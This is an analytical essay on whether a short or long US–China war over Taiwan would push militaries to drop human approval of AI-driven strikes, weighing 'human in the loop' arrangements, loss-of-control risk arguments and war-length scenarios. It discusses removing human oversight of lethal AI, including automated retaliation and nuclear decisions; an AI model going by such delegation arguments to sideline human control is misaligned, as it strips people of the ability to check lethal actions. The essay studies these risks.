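# Short War or Long War: When Rivalry Would Force Militaries to Hand Control to AI

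## Why the length of a war matters for peacetime choices about military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, recommend strikes and guide drones, and some weapons can find and attack a target without a person approving the shot. The United States and China are deciding now, before any war between them, how far to go in that direction. People who study AI risk often argue that the two countries have little choice, because military rivalry pushes states to hand decisions to machines, and a state that refuses will lose to one that does not.

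That argument assumes the war would end before a state that held back could change its mind. Analysts disagree about whether a war between great powers would last weeks or years.

### The claim that rivalry leaves no choice

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give an early version of this argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, written at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They reason that sensors give commanders more information than people can absorb, so commanders use AI to make sense of it. The side with AI then acts faster, which speeds up the fighting and makes it harder for people on either side to make good decisions in time. Eventually, they argue, people can no longer follow the battle and have to hand the decisions to AI.

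"Short War or Long War" gives an example with made-up numbers. Leaders might estimate that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that refraining carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. People who see the war as a fight for survival may accept the 10 percent risk.

The calculation leaves out the chance of losing the war after delegating. If autonomy cuts the chance of defeat from 99 percent to 50, a desperate leader might well accept a terrible 10 percent risk. If it cuts the chance from 55 percent to 50, the same risk brings very little benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to match one another until nobody gains much of an advantage, which suggests that delegating would reduce the chance of defeat only slightly for a state that keeps pace, but much more for one that does not. So the case depends on what happens to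 a state that falls behind and how long it stays behind.

Their illustrative story also depends on speed. In it, military officials fear a surprise attack that does decisive damage before they can respond, so they automate retaliation, although they would prefer that every country automated less.

More recent versions of the argument depend less on a single sudden attack. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that military leaders who compare human-controlled systems with AI will "inevitably conclude" that the AI should replace the operators, since it is faster and may be cheaper. Turning down a superior system may even look irresponsible. They build on the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which competition slowly erodes human influence. But the conclusion is inevitable only if the AI really is superior at the task,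 and a peacetime military has limited means of finding that out.

### What a military hands over when it delegates

Delegation means giving a machine a decision that a person made before. For example, a drone that hunts for missile launchers behind enemy lines can attack with or without operator approval, using the same airframe and warhead. With operator approval, the drone's software spots a vehicle, marks it as a probable launcher and sends a picture over a radio link. The drone dives only after an operator looks at the picture, decides that the vehicle is a launcher and not a fuel truck, and sends back permission. Without operator approval, the software makes the same identification and the drone dives at once.

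How much the operator's step hinders an attack depends on the fight. It adds seconds or minutes, in which the launcher may drive away. It needs a working radio link, so an enemy who jams the link leaves the drone circling over a target it may not attack. Somebody must also look at every picture, which is manageable for ten drones but a serious staffing problem for a thousand. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, gives roughly these reasons for the move toward autonomy: speed, cost and resistance to jamming. But the operator sometimes stops the drone from attacking the fuel truck and killing its driver.

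Militaries describe these arrangements by the person's place in the "loop" of finding, deciding and firing. A human in the loop must approve each engagement, as in the example where the drone needs permission to strike. A human on the loop supervises and can stop the machine, so the drone attacks unless the operator intervenes. The drone no longer has to wait for approval, but the operator can stop a mistaken attack only if the radio link works and they notice the mistake in time. A human out of the loop neither approves engagements nor supervises the machine. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains these terms as the US military uses them. It also gives the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on, with no more input from an operator.

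Labels such as "human in the loop" can overstate how much control the human has. Grey and Segerie point out that operators under battlefield stress may have only seconds to check a target that a computer suggests, and that people in similar high-pressure jobs tend to trust the machine. A weapon with a human in the loop may then behave much like an autonomous one. Proponents of the competitive argument rarely spell out that a military gains little speed by dropping a human check that has already become a reflex.

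Which decision a military delegates also matters. Letting a drone finish its dive when the radio link fails and letting software launch a retaliatory strike are both delegation, but the second is much closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues fear. A strong military case for delegating the drone's dive does not justify delegating the retaliatory strike.

### Pressure before a war and pressure during one

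Delegation pressure is the military disadvantage, real or feared, of keeping a person involved in a decision that a rival has given to a machine. It can affect a state before or during a war, and it works differently in each case.

Before a war, the pressure comes from fear of being behind. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior US defense officials have said that the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In a January 9 AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now also calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He wanted US forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum clearly shows that officials feel the pressure,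 but it covers AI across the whole department, from paperwork to planning strikes, and contains no order to drop human approval of attacks. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that a planned command for autonomous warfare now has a timetable.

This fear can be mistaken. In peacetime neither side sees the other's machines fight, so each guesses at the other's abilities from exercises, procurement and boasts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that the thought "the other side might be doing it" may rest on threats hyped by sellers of military AI, and on talk of a race that may be more rhetoric than reality. If so, both sides could give up control to solve a problem neither had. Peacetime pressure is therefore weak evidence of a real military advantage, since it would feel the same either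 way, though the threat could still be real.

During a war, the pressure to hand control to AI comes from losses. Operators die, jamming cuts the links to aircraft, and the enemy hits targets faster than a staff can approve its own strikes. Commanders know much more about how useful autonomy is because they can see it work or fail, but they have less time to test anything and more reason to take risks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

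The expected length of a war affects whether a government hands decisions to AI before the war starts. A government that expects to fight for years can watch how the war goes and delegate later if it must. If it expects the war to end in three weeks, it won't have time to do that, so it has to apply wartime reasoning in peacetime. Hegseth's memorandum does this openly, with its instruction to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war."

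The prospect of a long war is only partly reassuring to people who want humans to keep control. It removes the reason to hand control to AI before the fighting starts, but a state may still do so later in the war. US policy already lets a senior official waive the special review of autonomous weapons for urgent military need.

### When holding back would be decisive

A peacetime choice to hold back is decisive only if three things are true together.

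1. Delegation gives a real advantage, one large enough to change who wins.
2. The time to decision is shorter than the time to adapt. Time to decision runs from the first attack until the fighting settles the outcome in question. Time to adapt is how long the side that held back needs to field the capability it lacks, in numbers that matter.
3. The side that held back cannot reverse the loss later, whether by counterattack, by bargaining or with the help of allies.

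If any of these fails, restraint may still cost ships, ground and lives. It does not by itself lose the war.

An invented example illustrates the second condition. Country A requires an operator to approve every drone strike, while Country B lets its drones attack on their own, which gives B a real advantage. A needs 90 days to write and test the software, retrain its units and field enough autonomous drones to matter. Suppose B attacks and the fighting settles the outcome on day 21. A is 69 days short, and its peacetime rule has lost it the war, provided that it cannot undo the result. If the fighting instead settles the outcome on day 300, A fights at a disadvantage for 90 days and on equal terms for the remaining 210, or 70 percent of the war. Its restraint has made the opening bloodier, but the result depends mostly on other things.

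In the example, the 90 days begin when A decides to adapt, which may be before the war starts. If A sees B's preparations and starts work 75 days before the attack, its drones arrive on day 15, in time even for the short war. A government that doubts it would recognize the warning or act on it should not count on those 75 days.

The length of the fighting and the time to decision can also differ. If a war lasts 300 days but B captures A's only large port on day 21 and A never gets it back, the time to decision for the port is 21 days. A has months afterward to adapt but no way to recover the port. This is the danger of a fait accompli, a quick seizure meant to leave others with a result they would have to go to war to reverse. If A can instead retake the port on day 200 with its new drones, the third condition fails, and the peacetime rule hurt A without deciding the outcome.

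The first condition can also fail. If B's drones strike decoys instead of real targets, A loses nothing by keeping its operators and may gain something. Anyone who claims that rivalry forces militaries to give up control is therefore making claims about weapons, time and politics.

### Taiwan as the main case

Analysts argue most about a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026) puts the Taiwan Strait at roughly 70 nautical miles (about 130 kilometers) at its narrowest. US forces would come from much farther away. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, gives the distance as more than 1,700 miles from Guam and over 5,000 from Hawaii, and Geopolitical Futures' *The Shifting Balance in the Taiwan Strait* puts the voyage from the US West Coast at about two weeks in good conditions. What the United States could do in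 the opening days would thus depend heavily on the forces it already had nearby. It has no treaty duty to defend Taiwan and leaves it deliberately unclear whether it would. The PLA (People's Liberation Army, the armed forces of China's Communist Party) could fire missiles, seize small outlying islands, blockade Taiwan or invade it. An invasion is the riskiest of these, because Chinese troops would have to cross the strait, hold a beachhead and then fight through mountains and dense cities. The Pentagon also considers it the most decisive, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. An invasion could succeed or fail at the beaches within days or weeks. A blockade could take far longer, because it would work by wearing Taiwan down through its dependence on outside supplies of energy and food. Beijing's choice between the two would largely determine the time to decision.

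Chinese military thinking points toward both short and long wars. According to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), if the PLA cannot avoid a war, its task is to seize the initiative and limit the war's cost and duration. Beijing has also learned from the war in Ukraine about the danger of a protracted conflict, and PLA writers describe a war with the United States as a "national total war," meaning one that mobilizes the whole country's resources, probably for limited political ends.

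Some analysts expect a short war, settled in days or weeks by the troops, weapons, stocks and software each side has when it begins. A state that had held back on autonomy would then have no time to catch up. Others expect a war lasting many months or years, decided by production, endurance and learning. In that case, a state could keep its human operators in peacetime and delegate to AI later if it had to. Still others think peacetime preparation decides either kind of war, because the factories, trained people and tested software a state has beforehand determine both how well it fights in the first week and how fast it can change after that.

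## The view that a war over Taiwan would be decided in its first weeks

Analysts who expect a short war over Taiwan think that if China invades, it will be clear within the first weeks whether its troops can get ashore in strength and take Taipei. They do not necessarily expect all fighting to stop within a month. Forces already in the region would do nearly all the fighting in those first weeks, so a government that discovered a weakness on the third day could not fix it in time.

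### Why Beijing would want a quick war

Curlee (2026), in *The Short-War Illusion*, argues that the PLA's main problem is taking Taiwan before the United States and its allies can respond. Most US forces would need weeks, if not months, to mobilize and cross the Pacific. The fastest plan is therefore the most attractive: kill or capture Taiwan's leaders, rush troops across the strait and take the capital. Washington would then face a fait accompli. Chinese leaders may doubt that an American president would fight. But Curlee, a former CIA analyst, points out that PLA planners cannot bet the regime's survival on the United States staying out, so they still have to plan to win before US forces arrive.

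Beijing also has political reasons to want a short war. It fears that a long war could widen into a global one, and that a failed invasion would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. PLA writers favor speed for a military reason, arguing that the first battles settle which side holds the initiative. One urged commanders to spare no effort to gain it once war is inevitable.

Curlee herself does not expect a war over Taiwan to be short. She worries that Xi Jinping's purge of senior commanders has removed people who might have told him that a quick victory was unlikely. But for the argument about AI, a mistaken expectation can matter as much as a correct one, because a government that expects a short war will prepare for one in peacetime, whether or not the war turns out to be short.

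### Attacking the system instead of the army

The PLA hopes to win quickly through what US analysts call systems-destruction warfare. PLA thinkers see modern war as a contest between "operational systems," the networks of sensors, headquarters, weapons and supplies that let a force fight as one. According to RAND, a US research organization, they think a side now wins by paralyzing or destroying the enemy's system rather than by annihilating its forces. The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC 2025) lists five parts of that system that the PLA aims to disable: command, firepower-strike, information, intelligence and support. Each part depends on critical nodes, and losing them can disable the whole system.

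A Taiwanese truck-mounted missile launcher waiting to sink landing ships needs a radar to find a ship, a headquarters to assign the target, a link to carry the order and another truck with reloads. The PLA could hunt for the launcher, which moves and hides. Or it could destroy the radar, bomb the headquarters and jam the link, and the launcher would sit undamaged while the fleet sailed past. Breaking these connections across the island might take days, while destroying every launcher might take months.

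Curlee expects the opening strikes to hit the political leadership in Taipei and the command posts and sensors that connect it to its forces. At the Zhurihe training base in Inner Mongolia, Chinese troops rehearse storming a full-scale replica of Taiwan's presidential office. She also expects China to try to cut the two dozen undersea cables that carry nearly all of Taiwan's international communications.

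According to Wuthnow's (2026) teaching slides for the US National Defense University, the PLA hopes that an enemy whose system cannot function "loses the will and ability to resist." The slides add that this depends on China's own system continuing to work. The United States and Taiwan would be attacking Chinese radars and headquarters at the same time.

The theory also conflates the ability to fight with the will to fight. Bombs can destroy a headquarters, but a unit that has lost contact with Taipei may keep fighting. Curlee notes that strikes on leaders failed to end resistance in Ukraine in 2022 and in Iran in 2026, because a modern state can pass authority to other people. Taiwan may be an easier target, since its leaders are concentrated in one metropolitan area and it has never tested its line of succession.

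She proposes that Taiwan give authority in advance to lower commanders, so that the state can "fight on headless." This delegates control to people rather than to AI. It would help the missile crew in the example, who could find and choose targets themselves if they had their own radar, but it wouldn't help a drone in flight that has lost contact with its operator.

### Stopping the invasion at sea

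US planners accept the same deadline and want to keep China from meeting it. Their strategy is denial, which means stopping an attacker from taking its objective rather than punishing it afterwards. Its best-known advocate is Elbridge Colby, who set it out in his book *The Strategy of Denial* and is now under secretary of war for policy. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he believes China is preparing a rapid military move to seize territory such as Taiwan. In March, he told a Senate committee that the US military's "primary focus" is denial along the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines (Colby, 2026, *Statement of The Honorable Elbridge Colby, Under Secretary of War for Policy*). The 2026 National Defense Strategy, which he was presenting, does not mention Taiwan directly (CSIS, *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy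 Say About China?*).

Denial is plausible because an invasion fleet is exposed. Troops have to cross open water in a limited number of ships, then receive their fuel and ammunition by the same route. The defenders can succeed without defeating the PLA if they sink enough transports that the troops who land cannot be reinforced. Mines can help even if they sink few ships. Curlee expects a determined navy to push through a minefield, but sweeping mines under fire would wreck its timetable. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the region, has described a plan to fill the strait with drones for a month, which TechSpot quotes him as saying "buys me the time for the rest of everything." He evidently does not expect the war to end within that month.

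Some Americans want to go further and win outright at the start. *Win fast or lose big against China* (Gericke, 2025), an essay for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls a long war "a losing hand for the United States." Gericke, a retired Army major general, reasons that a war grows more destructive and harder to control the longer it lasts. Each side would do more damage to the other's satellites, networks and communications, which he sees as the real risk of escalation. He thinks both governments have reason to settle a limited regional war fast, since neither seeks to eliminate the other. He adds that if Washington seems resigned to losing the first battle, it will deter China less. As a warning, he cites the Philippines in 1942, where US garrisons could not maneuver or strike hard enough to stop the Japanese invasion, and three more years of war followed.

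These are good reasons to want a short war, but weaker evidence that the United States could have one. Gericke's suggested template, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, lasted nineteen months. He would also allow Army units up to six months to reach their wartime positions, and by then a battle for Taiwan's beaches would be long over. He concedes that winning early is "not a panacea." Japan won at Pearl Harbor but missed the American carriers and left the submarine base and fuel stocks intact, and the United States used all three to fight back.

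The Chinese and American plans cannot both succeed, and a clear win for one side would not force the other to stop. In *The 2024 Carlisle Conference on the PLA*, edited by Arostegui (2026), Jerad Harper of the US Army War College observes that both countries intend to end a war quickly and train mostly for a "short, sharp war." Yet great powers have often kept fighting when the first clash did not settle the war. Harper classes a war as protracted if it has not ended after 30 to 45 days.

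An early defeat is also more likely to be final for Taiwan than for China. If China takes the island, the United States can reverse that only by landing its own forces against a PLA operating close to home. China can try again even if the defenders sink its fleet, because it still has its shipyards and its position across the strait.

### The 1973 war and the first battle

The US Army has organized itself around the first battle before. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the fighting lasted less than three weeks. The Arab armies used Soviet doctrine and weapons while Israel used American ones, according to DVIDS's *Active Defense gives way to AirLand Battle*, an official history. American officers had spent years on Vietnam while the Soviet bloc strengthened its forces in Europe, and they could study the 1973 war as a preview of one they might have to fight there.

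The losses alarmed them. In the largest tank battles for 30 years, both sides' losses came close to 50 percent in under two weeks, according to the U.S. Army's field manual *Operations* (1976), better known as FM 100-5. Missiles and antiaircraft guns greatly reduced the air support that tanks had relied on since 1940. *Operations* attributes the losses to weapons that had become much more accurate. At 1,500 meters, a US medium tank of the Second World War had to fire 13 rounds for an even chance of hitting a stationary tank, while the standard tank of the mid-1970s had to fire only one.

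The U.S. Army concluded that the first battle of the next war "could well be its last battle." Both armies might quickly exhaust themselves, and other countries might press them to stop. The United States was used to winning with soldiers and equipment it mobilized after a war began, but in central Europe its troops would have to fight outnumbered, at the end of a long supply line and mostly with what they had. The Army therefore decided to "prepare to win the first battle" above all else. Units could no longer count on training after mobilization and had to be ready all the time.

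The 1973 war is an awkward precedent for this doctrine. Israel did badly in the first days and lost ground in the Sinai, but its troops had crossed the Suez Canal westward before the ceasefire. The losses supported the manual's point about how fast modern weapons could use up an army, though the course of the war suggested that an army could lose its first battle and recover within weeks. According to *Lessons from the Arab-Israeli War*, an account reposted by Isegoria, the war was not the doctrine's only foundation, and the Israelis thought parts of the doctrine did not suit them. General William DePuy, who directed the work on the manual, also wanted it to shake up the Army after Vietnam. The U.S. Army's *AirLand battle emerges* recounts that critics almost immediately attacked the manual for overemphasizing defense. A new edition followed in 1982. The Warsaw Pact never attacked, so there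 was no test of whether the first battle in Europe would have been the last.

DePuy's mixed motives have a modern counterpart. *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* (Lee, 2025) describes US planning as tightly focused on one case, a large Chinese landing that US forces rush to defeat. Lee, a political scientist at RAND, thinks this is a sensible worst case to prepare for. But she warns that relying on one scenario can support "service parochialisms," each service's preference for its own missions and equipment, and can let planners assume away the hardest problems, such as moving supplies under attack. Gericke's essay may be an example, since he thinks the Army would have to win a war that others in Washington describe as mainly a naval and air fight. He also wants the Army to give up one of its own new armored vehicles, though, so he is not simply defending its budget. A convenient scenario can still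 be the right one, but if planners like it partly because it suits their service, its popularity is weak evidence of how long a war would last.

### From a short war to delegation in peacetime

The reasoning in the 1976 manual also applies to AI. If the first weeks settle who holds Taiwan, the result depends on the weapons, software and trained units that each side has in place at the start. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) says smaller drones would be hard to bring to Taiwan once a war had begun, because transport aircraft and ships would be needed elsewhere and would have to reach the island under fire. It suggests that the United States consider storing some there beforehand, if the military benefit justifies the risk of provoking Beijing.

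The same goes for human approval. Like Country A in the 21-day war, a state that needs longer than a few weeks to drop the requirement would fight the whole war with it in place. Petraeus, a retired general who led the CIA, and Flanagan argue in *The Autonomous Battlefield and Why the U.S. Military Isn't Ready for It* that such a state would be defeated: "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." They argue that machines already carry out missions faster than people can, and that jamming cuts operators off from their weapons. If they are right, a state that expects a short war must give up the approval requirement before the war starts.

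None of these sources makes the whole argument. Gericke does not discuss AI. CNAS is concerned with where to keep drones, not with who approves their attacks. Petraeus and Flanagan argue from speed and jamming, which would also matter in a three-year war. The idea that the prospect of a short war would lead militaries to delegate control to AI in peacetime is an inference from these claims combined. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest with their story of officials who automate retaliation because they fear a decisive surprise attack.

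The inference is weak because it assumes that changing the rule requiring operator approval takes as long as acquiring the weapon. Drones have to cross an ocean, but permission to attack can be a setting in software. A state could build drones able to strike on their own, test that mode thoroughly, train its units to use it and still require operator approval until a war began. It could then change the rule within hours. The prospect of a short war is therefore a strong argument for developing autonomous weapons in peacetime, but a much weaker one for letting them attack without approval in peacetime.

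Systems-destruction warfare makes that compromise harder to rely on. The PLA would aim its first strikes at the headquarters that would order the change of setting and the links that would carry the order. A government that waited for the first missile might be unable to reach its units. Governments would therefore be tempted to give the order during the crisis, while diplomats were still talking, or to instruct commanders beforehand to switch modes whenever they lost contact. The second option would be a peacetime decision to delegate after all, although a person would still approve every strike until the attack came.

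If the war would be short, a defender has a stronger case than an attacker for delegating control to AI early. Beijing would choose the date of an invasion and could wait until its own autonomous weapons were ready, at the risk that its opponents would improve in the meantime. Taiwan and the United States would have to be ready on a day they did not choose, and they have more to lose from a bad opening.

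US officials have so far accepted part of the inference. The Pentagon declared "now is the time to scale" when it made its case for Replicator, a program to field large numbers of autonomous systems quickly. In the same passage, which the Belfer Center quotes, it promised to remain "steadfast to our responsible and ethical approach to AI and autonomous systems." Officials wanted the machines in place before a war, but did not suggest that this required dropping their rules for using them.

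Planning for a short war can even slow the move to autonomy. Lee worries that planners who focus on a near-term fight over Taiwan will buy what they can field soon and neglect technology that takes longer, including "fully autonomous robotic systems." Suppose a state needs four years to build and properly test an autonomous mode for its drones. If war comes in two years, human operators will still be approving strikes whatever the state decides today, unless it deploys the software before testing is finished. If war comes in eight years, holding back today could still matter, but the state has four years to reconsider. The hardest case is a war expected in about four years, because a delay of a few months could leave the state without the capability on the first day, and its officials would have the strongest reason to cut testing short.

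## The view that it would become a long war of attrition

Other analysts think the battle for Taiwan's beaches would only begin the war. In *Washington Is Preparing for the Wrong War With China*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Brands and Beckley (2021) predicted a long and messy war and warned that US planners seemed to believe they could win a short one by blunting a Chinese invasion. In *The Big One* (2024), published in the same magazine, the defense consultant Andrew Krepinevich called a protracted conventional war between China and a US-led coalition "perhaps likely." Greitens (2025), in *Pathways to Protraction*, quotes the analyst Iskander Rehman, who expects a war of attrition across several theaters that would directly threaten the American homeland.

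These analysts define a long war differently. Harper's threshold is 30 to 45 days, while Krepinevich's earlier study, CNAS's *Protracted Great-Power War* (2020), uses 18 months. Andrew Metrick's *Rolling the Iron Dice* (CNAS, 2023) gives no number. It defines a war as protracted when it has lasted longer than its leaders expected and both sides have exhausted and rebuilt their forces at least once.

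Whether a protracted war would give militaries time to field AI depends on how "protracted" is defined. Country A, in the earlier example, needed 90 days to field autonomous drones. A war that ended on day 60 would be protracted by Harper's definition, but Country A would have fought all of it with human operators. An 18-month war would give Country A about 15 months with its new drones.

### Why a landing might not settle the war

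In the US Army War College volume edited by Arostegui, Harper describes three ways a war could outlast the battle for the island. In one, the PLA fails to take it. According to Greitens, few analysts of China's politics and military think Xi Jinping would then give up. Xi has tied unification to his promise of "national rejuvenation" by 2049, and if he might lose power by stopping, he has little more to lose by continuing. He might therefore prolong the war to try to exhaust Taiwan and its supporters. He could fall back on a blockade, which a PLA text from 2006 describes as a large-scale, long-term operation. Greitens doubts that a blockade would guarantee victory either, so the kind of fighting might change more than once.

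In Harper's second case, the PLA gets ashore but stalls, and its supplies still have to cross the strait under attack. *The protraction trap* (2026), an essay in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, suggests that being close to the battlefield may help an attacker less than it seems to. An invader depends on a few ports and temporary piers, while the United States and its allies could repeatedly repair and restock their rear bases.

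In Harper's third case, the landing succeeds but the United States and its allies keep fighting. Resistance on the island might also continue. *The Art of Protracted War*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, describes a hypothetical Taiwanese insurgency that, with American support, wears down the occupiers.

Harper has doubts about this third case. He expects that for roughly the first six months, US factories could not replace what the war consumed, and the United States would rely on countries outside the war for munitions, much as Ukraine does. If China captured Taiwan, those countries might see no reason to keep supplying a coalition that could no longer win, and the loss of supplies could end the war. The argument for a long war is therefore stronger if the landing fails or stalls than if it succeeds quickly, as people who worry about a fait accompli fear.

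### Why the governments would find it hard to stop

Great powers have the territory and resources to survive early defeats. Krepinevich adds that they have kept fighting in the past because they wanted a victory that would justify the losses they had already suffered, or because they hoped that a neutral power would join them or that the enemy would lose heart. Sometimes their aims left no room for compromise. That could easily be true of a war over who governs Taiwan.

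The Strategist describes how such pressures could reinforce one another. The attacker suffers unexpectedly heavy losses, but its leaders cannot back down because the public expects victory. Aircraft from the country under attack take refuge at a neighbor's airfields, which makes those airfields targets. The neighbor must either get more involved in the war or limit its role and weaken the alliance. The defenders prevent the attacker from winning but, fearing nuclear war, don't bomb its mainland bases. As losses mount, it becomes even harder for anyone to back down.

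Beijing could try to stop this process early. Greitens points out that Beijing has a political reason to leave Japan and other US allies alone, so that they stay out of the war, and a military reason to hit US bases on their territory before the aircraft there can take off. Nobody outside Beijing knows which would prevail. Sacks and Stares warn in *The Next Taiwan Crisis*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, that a war could involve several countries in the region and spill into other theaters.

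Governments may also not know when to stop fighting. Metrick expects a long gap between the point at which a military can no longer attack in strength and the point at which leaders agree to end the war. If the two sides have blinded each other's satellites and flooded each other's media with false reports, leaders may think they are winning when they are not. Greitens adds that China's leaders sometimes struggle to get accurate information from lower officials even in domestic crises. If they stir up nationalism to keep the public behind the war, they will also find it harder to accept a compromise.

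A long war would damage China's economy without necessarily ending its ability to fight. Hammes and Montgomery, in *Joint Warfighting Concept 2034-2044*, a 2024 discussion paper, put trade at 38 percent of China's GDP and say that 90 percent of that trade goes by sea. Railways could replace almost none of that shipping. They cite a RAND estimate that a long war might shrink China's economy by 25 to 35 percent, about as much as the US economy shrank in the Great Depression. Hammes and Montgomery do not think that cutting off China's oil and gas imports would decide the war, and Curlee reports that China has stored more than four months of seaborne oil imports. The Chinese government might well accept economic losses on that scale if it thought its survival was at stake.

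It is less clear that the United States would endure as much. In Curlee's account of the 2026 war with Iran, Washington signed a memorandum largely on Iranian terms after more than 100 days, although the ceasefire had collapsed by July. She thinks Washington had reached the limit of what it would endure for a war of choice. Greitens cites polls in which only 36 percent of Americans favored sending troops to defend Taiwan and 37 percent favored using the Navy to try to break a blockade. An attack on US forces might raise those numbers. If it did not, Washington might quit after three or four months, about when Country A's autonomous drones were reaching its units.

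### Whether the ammunition would run out first

Some analysts think the war would have to be short because both sides would run out of ammunition within weeks. Harper's own timetable seems to support them. He expects the United States and its allies to use up their precision weapons in the region within two weeks, and the rest of their arsenals within about two more weeks.

Hammes, of the National Defense University's research institute, and Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, reply that armies have used up their stocks before and kept fighting. In the US Civil War and the First World War, both sides quickly ran through their peacetime stocks. The shortages made the fighting less intense for up to a year while industry caught up, and then the wars went on for years. Hammes and Montgomery think the war in Ukraine is following the same pattern.

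Metrick goes further and argues that using up weapons would help make the war long. Once both sides have fired most of their long-range weapons, neither can easily hit the other's factories and shipyards, so each has enough freedom from attack to rebuild, which he calls sanctuary. Cyberattacks and economic pressure might slow the rebuilding, but he doesn't think they could prevent it. In the Atlantic Council's *There will be no ‘short, sharp’ war*, Brian Kerg, a US Marine planner, complains that war games teach officers little about this phase because the organizers usually stop after a few days of play.

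The historical reply shows that a war can continue through a shortage of ammunition, but Taiwan could still be won or lost before the factories caught up. The two sides may not run out at the same time, and Harper admits that Americans have an incomplete picture of Chinese stocks. If the defenders fired their last antiship missile while China still had transports, the shortage would bring a quick decision, because the remaining Chinese ships could cross in relative safety. And if the PLA already held Taipei and a working port when the fighting slackened, it could use the lull to dig in. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument that one side would win the island early than that the fighting would end early.

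### Whether nuclear weapons would cut the war short

Krepinevich accepts that a nuclear exchange could end a war long before either side wore the other down. He argues that a war between nuclear powers can last only if both limit vertical escalation (increases in the level of violence). Both would have a strong reason to do so, but he is not confident that they could.

Greitens describes several ways restraint might fail. A side that was losing might use a few nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. China also reportedly keeps some nuclear and conventional forces close together, so an American strike on the conventional forces might hit the nuclear ones, and Beijing might take it for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. These risks could grow after a bloody opening, when one side faced heavy casualties to win back what it had lost.

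If the limits held, they would tend to make the war longer, because each side would spare targets whose destruction might bring victory, such as bases and headquarters on the other's mainland. The political scientist Joshua Rovner, whom Greitens quotes, calls this a "sobering tradeoff," because efforts to avoid nuclear catastrophe could increase the chance of a long and grueling war. Neither side could hope to overthrow the other's government. Krepinevich expects the war to end in a negotiated settlement, after which the two countries would keep competing.

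Hammes and Montgomery concede that there is no precedent for a major conventional war between nuclear powers on this scale. Kerg imagines armies fighting on for three years after both sides have used tactical nuclear weapons, but he presents this as the plot of a novel. Governments might just as plausibly be frightened by the first nuclear threat and agree to a ceasefire within weeks. The nuclear objection therefore makes a long war less certain but doesn't rule it out.

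### What Chinese writers say about a long war

In China, the phrase "protracted war" is associated with "On Protracted War," a series of lectures that the Communist leader Mao Zedong gave in 1938, during the Japanese invasion. He argued that a weak country could not beat a strong one quickly and should not try. China should first retreat, giving up territory to gain time. Then, during a long stalemate, guerrillas would wear the enemy down while China gathered enough strength to counterattack. Above all, China should avoid staking its survival on a single decisive battle.

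In the War College volume, Daniel Rice of the Marine Corps War College finds that modern Chinese writers use the phrase "protracted war" loosely, often about the economy. In July 2020 Xi's Politburo said that China's economic problems "must be understood from the perspective of a protracted war." In *Weaponizing Patience*, Nuland (2026) examines how people now apply Mao's idea of stalemate to relations with the United States, and warns against using wartime analogies for peacetime rivalry. A Chinese official who talks about protracted war may therefore have no military plan in mind.

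PLA texts that discuss fighting advocate deciding a war quickly. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, describes a protracted strategy as one that weaker countries normally adopt. According to Greitens, the best-known texts on operations mention long wars mostly to warn against them. Hu Youcai took the possibility more seriously in a 2022 article for *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper. Hu thought that a war with a technologically stronger enemy would probably be long because neither side could win quickly. But he still wanted China to win the first battle, and to prepare in peacetime for the rest of the war.

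The war in Ukraine has given Chinese analysts a modern example of attrition, and Jake Rinaldi of the Army War College surveys their work. Huang Bin, a former manager at China's state aircraft company, wants larger reserves because a war of attrition "consumes a staggering amount of materiel." Zhao Xiaozhuo, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, compares the cost of weapons with the cost of what they destroy. A Stinger antiaircraft missile costs about $100,000 and many drones only a few thousand, while the aircraft and tanks they hit can cost millions. According to Rinaldi, Beijing mainly sees a need to counter such cheap weapons. Another lesson is how long it takes to find a counter to a new weapon. In a long war, each side keeps responding to the other's latest innovation, so starting with good equipment is not enough.

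These are published views, which may differ from the PLA's secret plans. According to the foreword of the War College volume, China is preparing for a long war, but Harper writes in the same volume that neither side is. Greitens's view may fall between these two. She writes that China has been building up its ability to withstand sanctions and lost trade, but she is unsure how far its leaders have thought through a war that fails to end quickly.

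### Delegating during the war instead of before it

Rinaldi and Metrick provide most of an argument about AI, although neither makes it and the remaining steps are inferred. If a long war is a series of innovations, a state that enters it without the best autonomous weapons can still acquire them. If exhaustion gives both sides time to rebuild, the state has a chance to acquire them then.

Suppose a state requires a person to approve every drone strike. It does badly in the opening weeks because the enemy jams its radio links and attacks faster, but it survives and gains evidence it lacked in peacetime. Its engineers can examine captured drones, and its commanders know which enemy weapons hit real targets and which hit decoys. It drops the approval rule where that would help and fights the rest of the war on more equal terms, so its restraint leads to early losses but not defeat.

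A state that waited to hand control to AI might learn reasons to keep people involved. Rinaldi cites two Chinese authors who study urban combat and conclude that unmanned systems would still need human operators, because buildings create blind spots for the machines. A state that waited could learn this from the enemy's losses, whereas one that delegated everything beforehand would learn it from its own.

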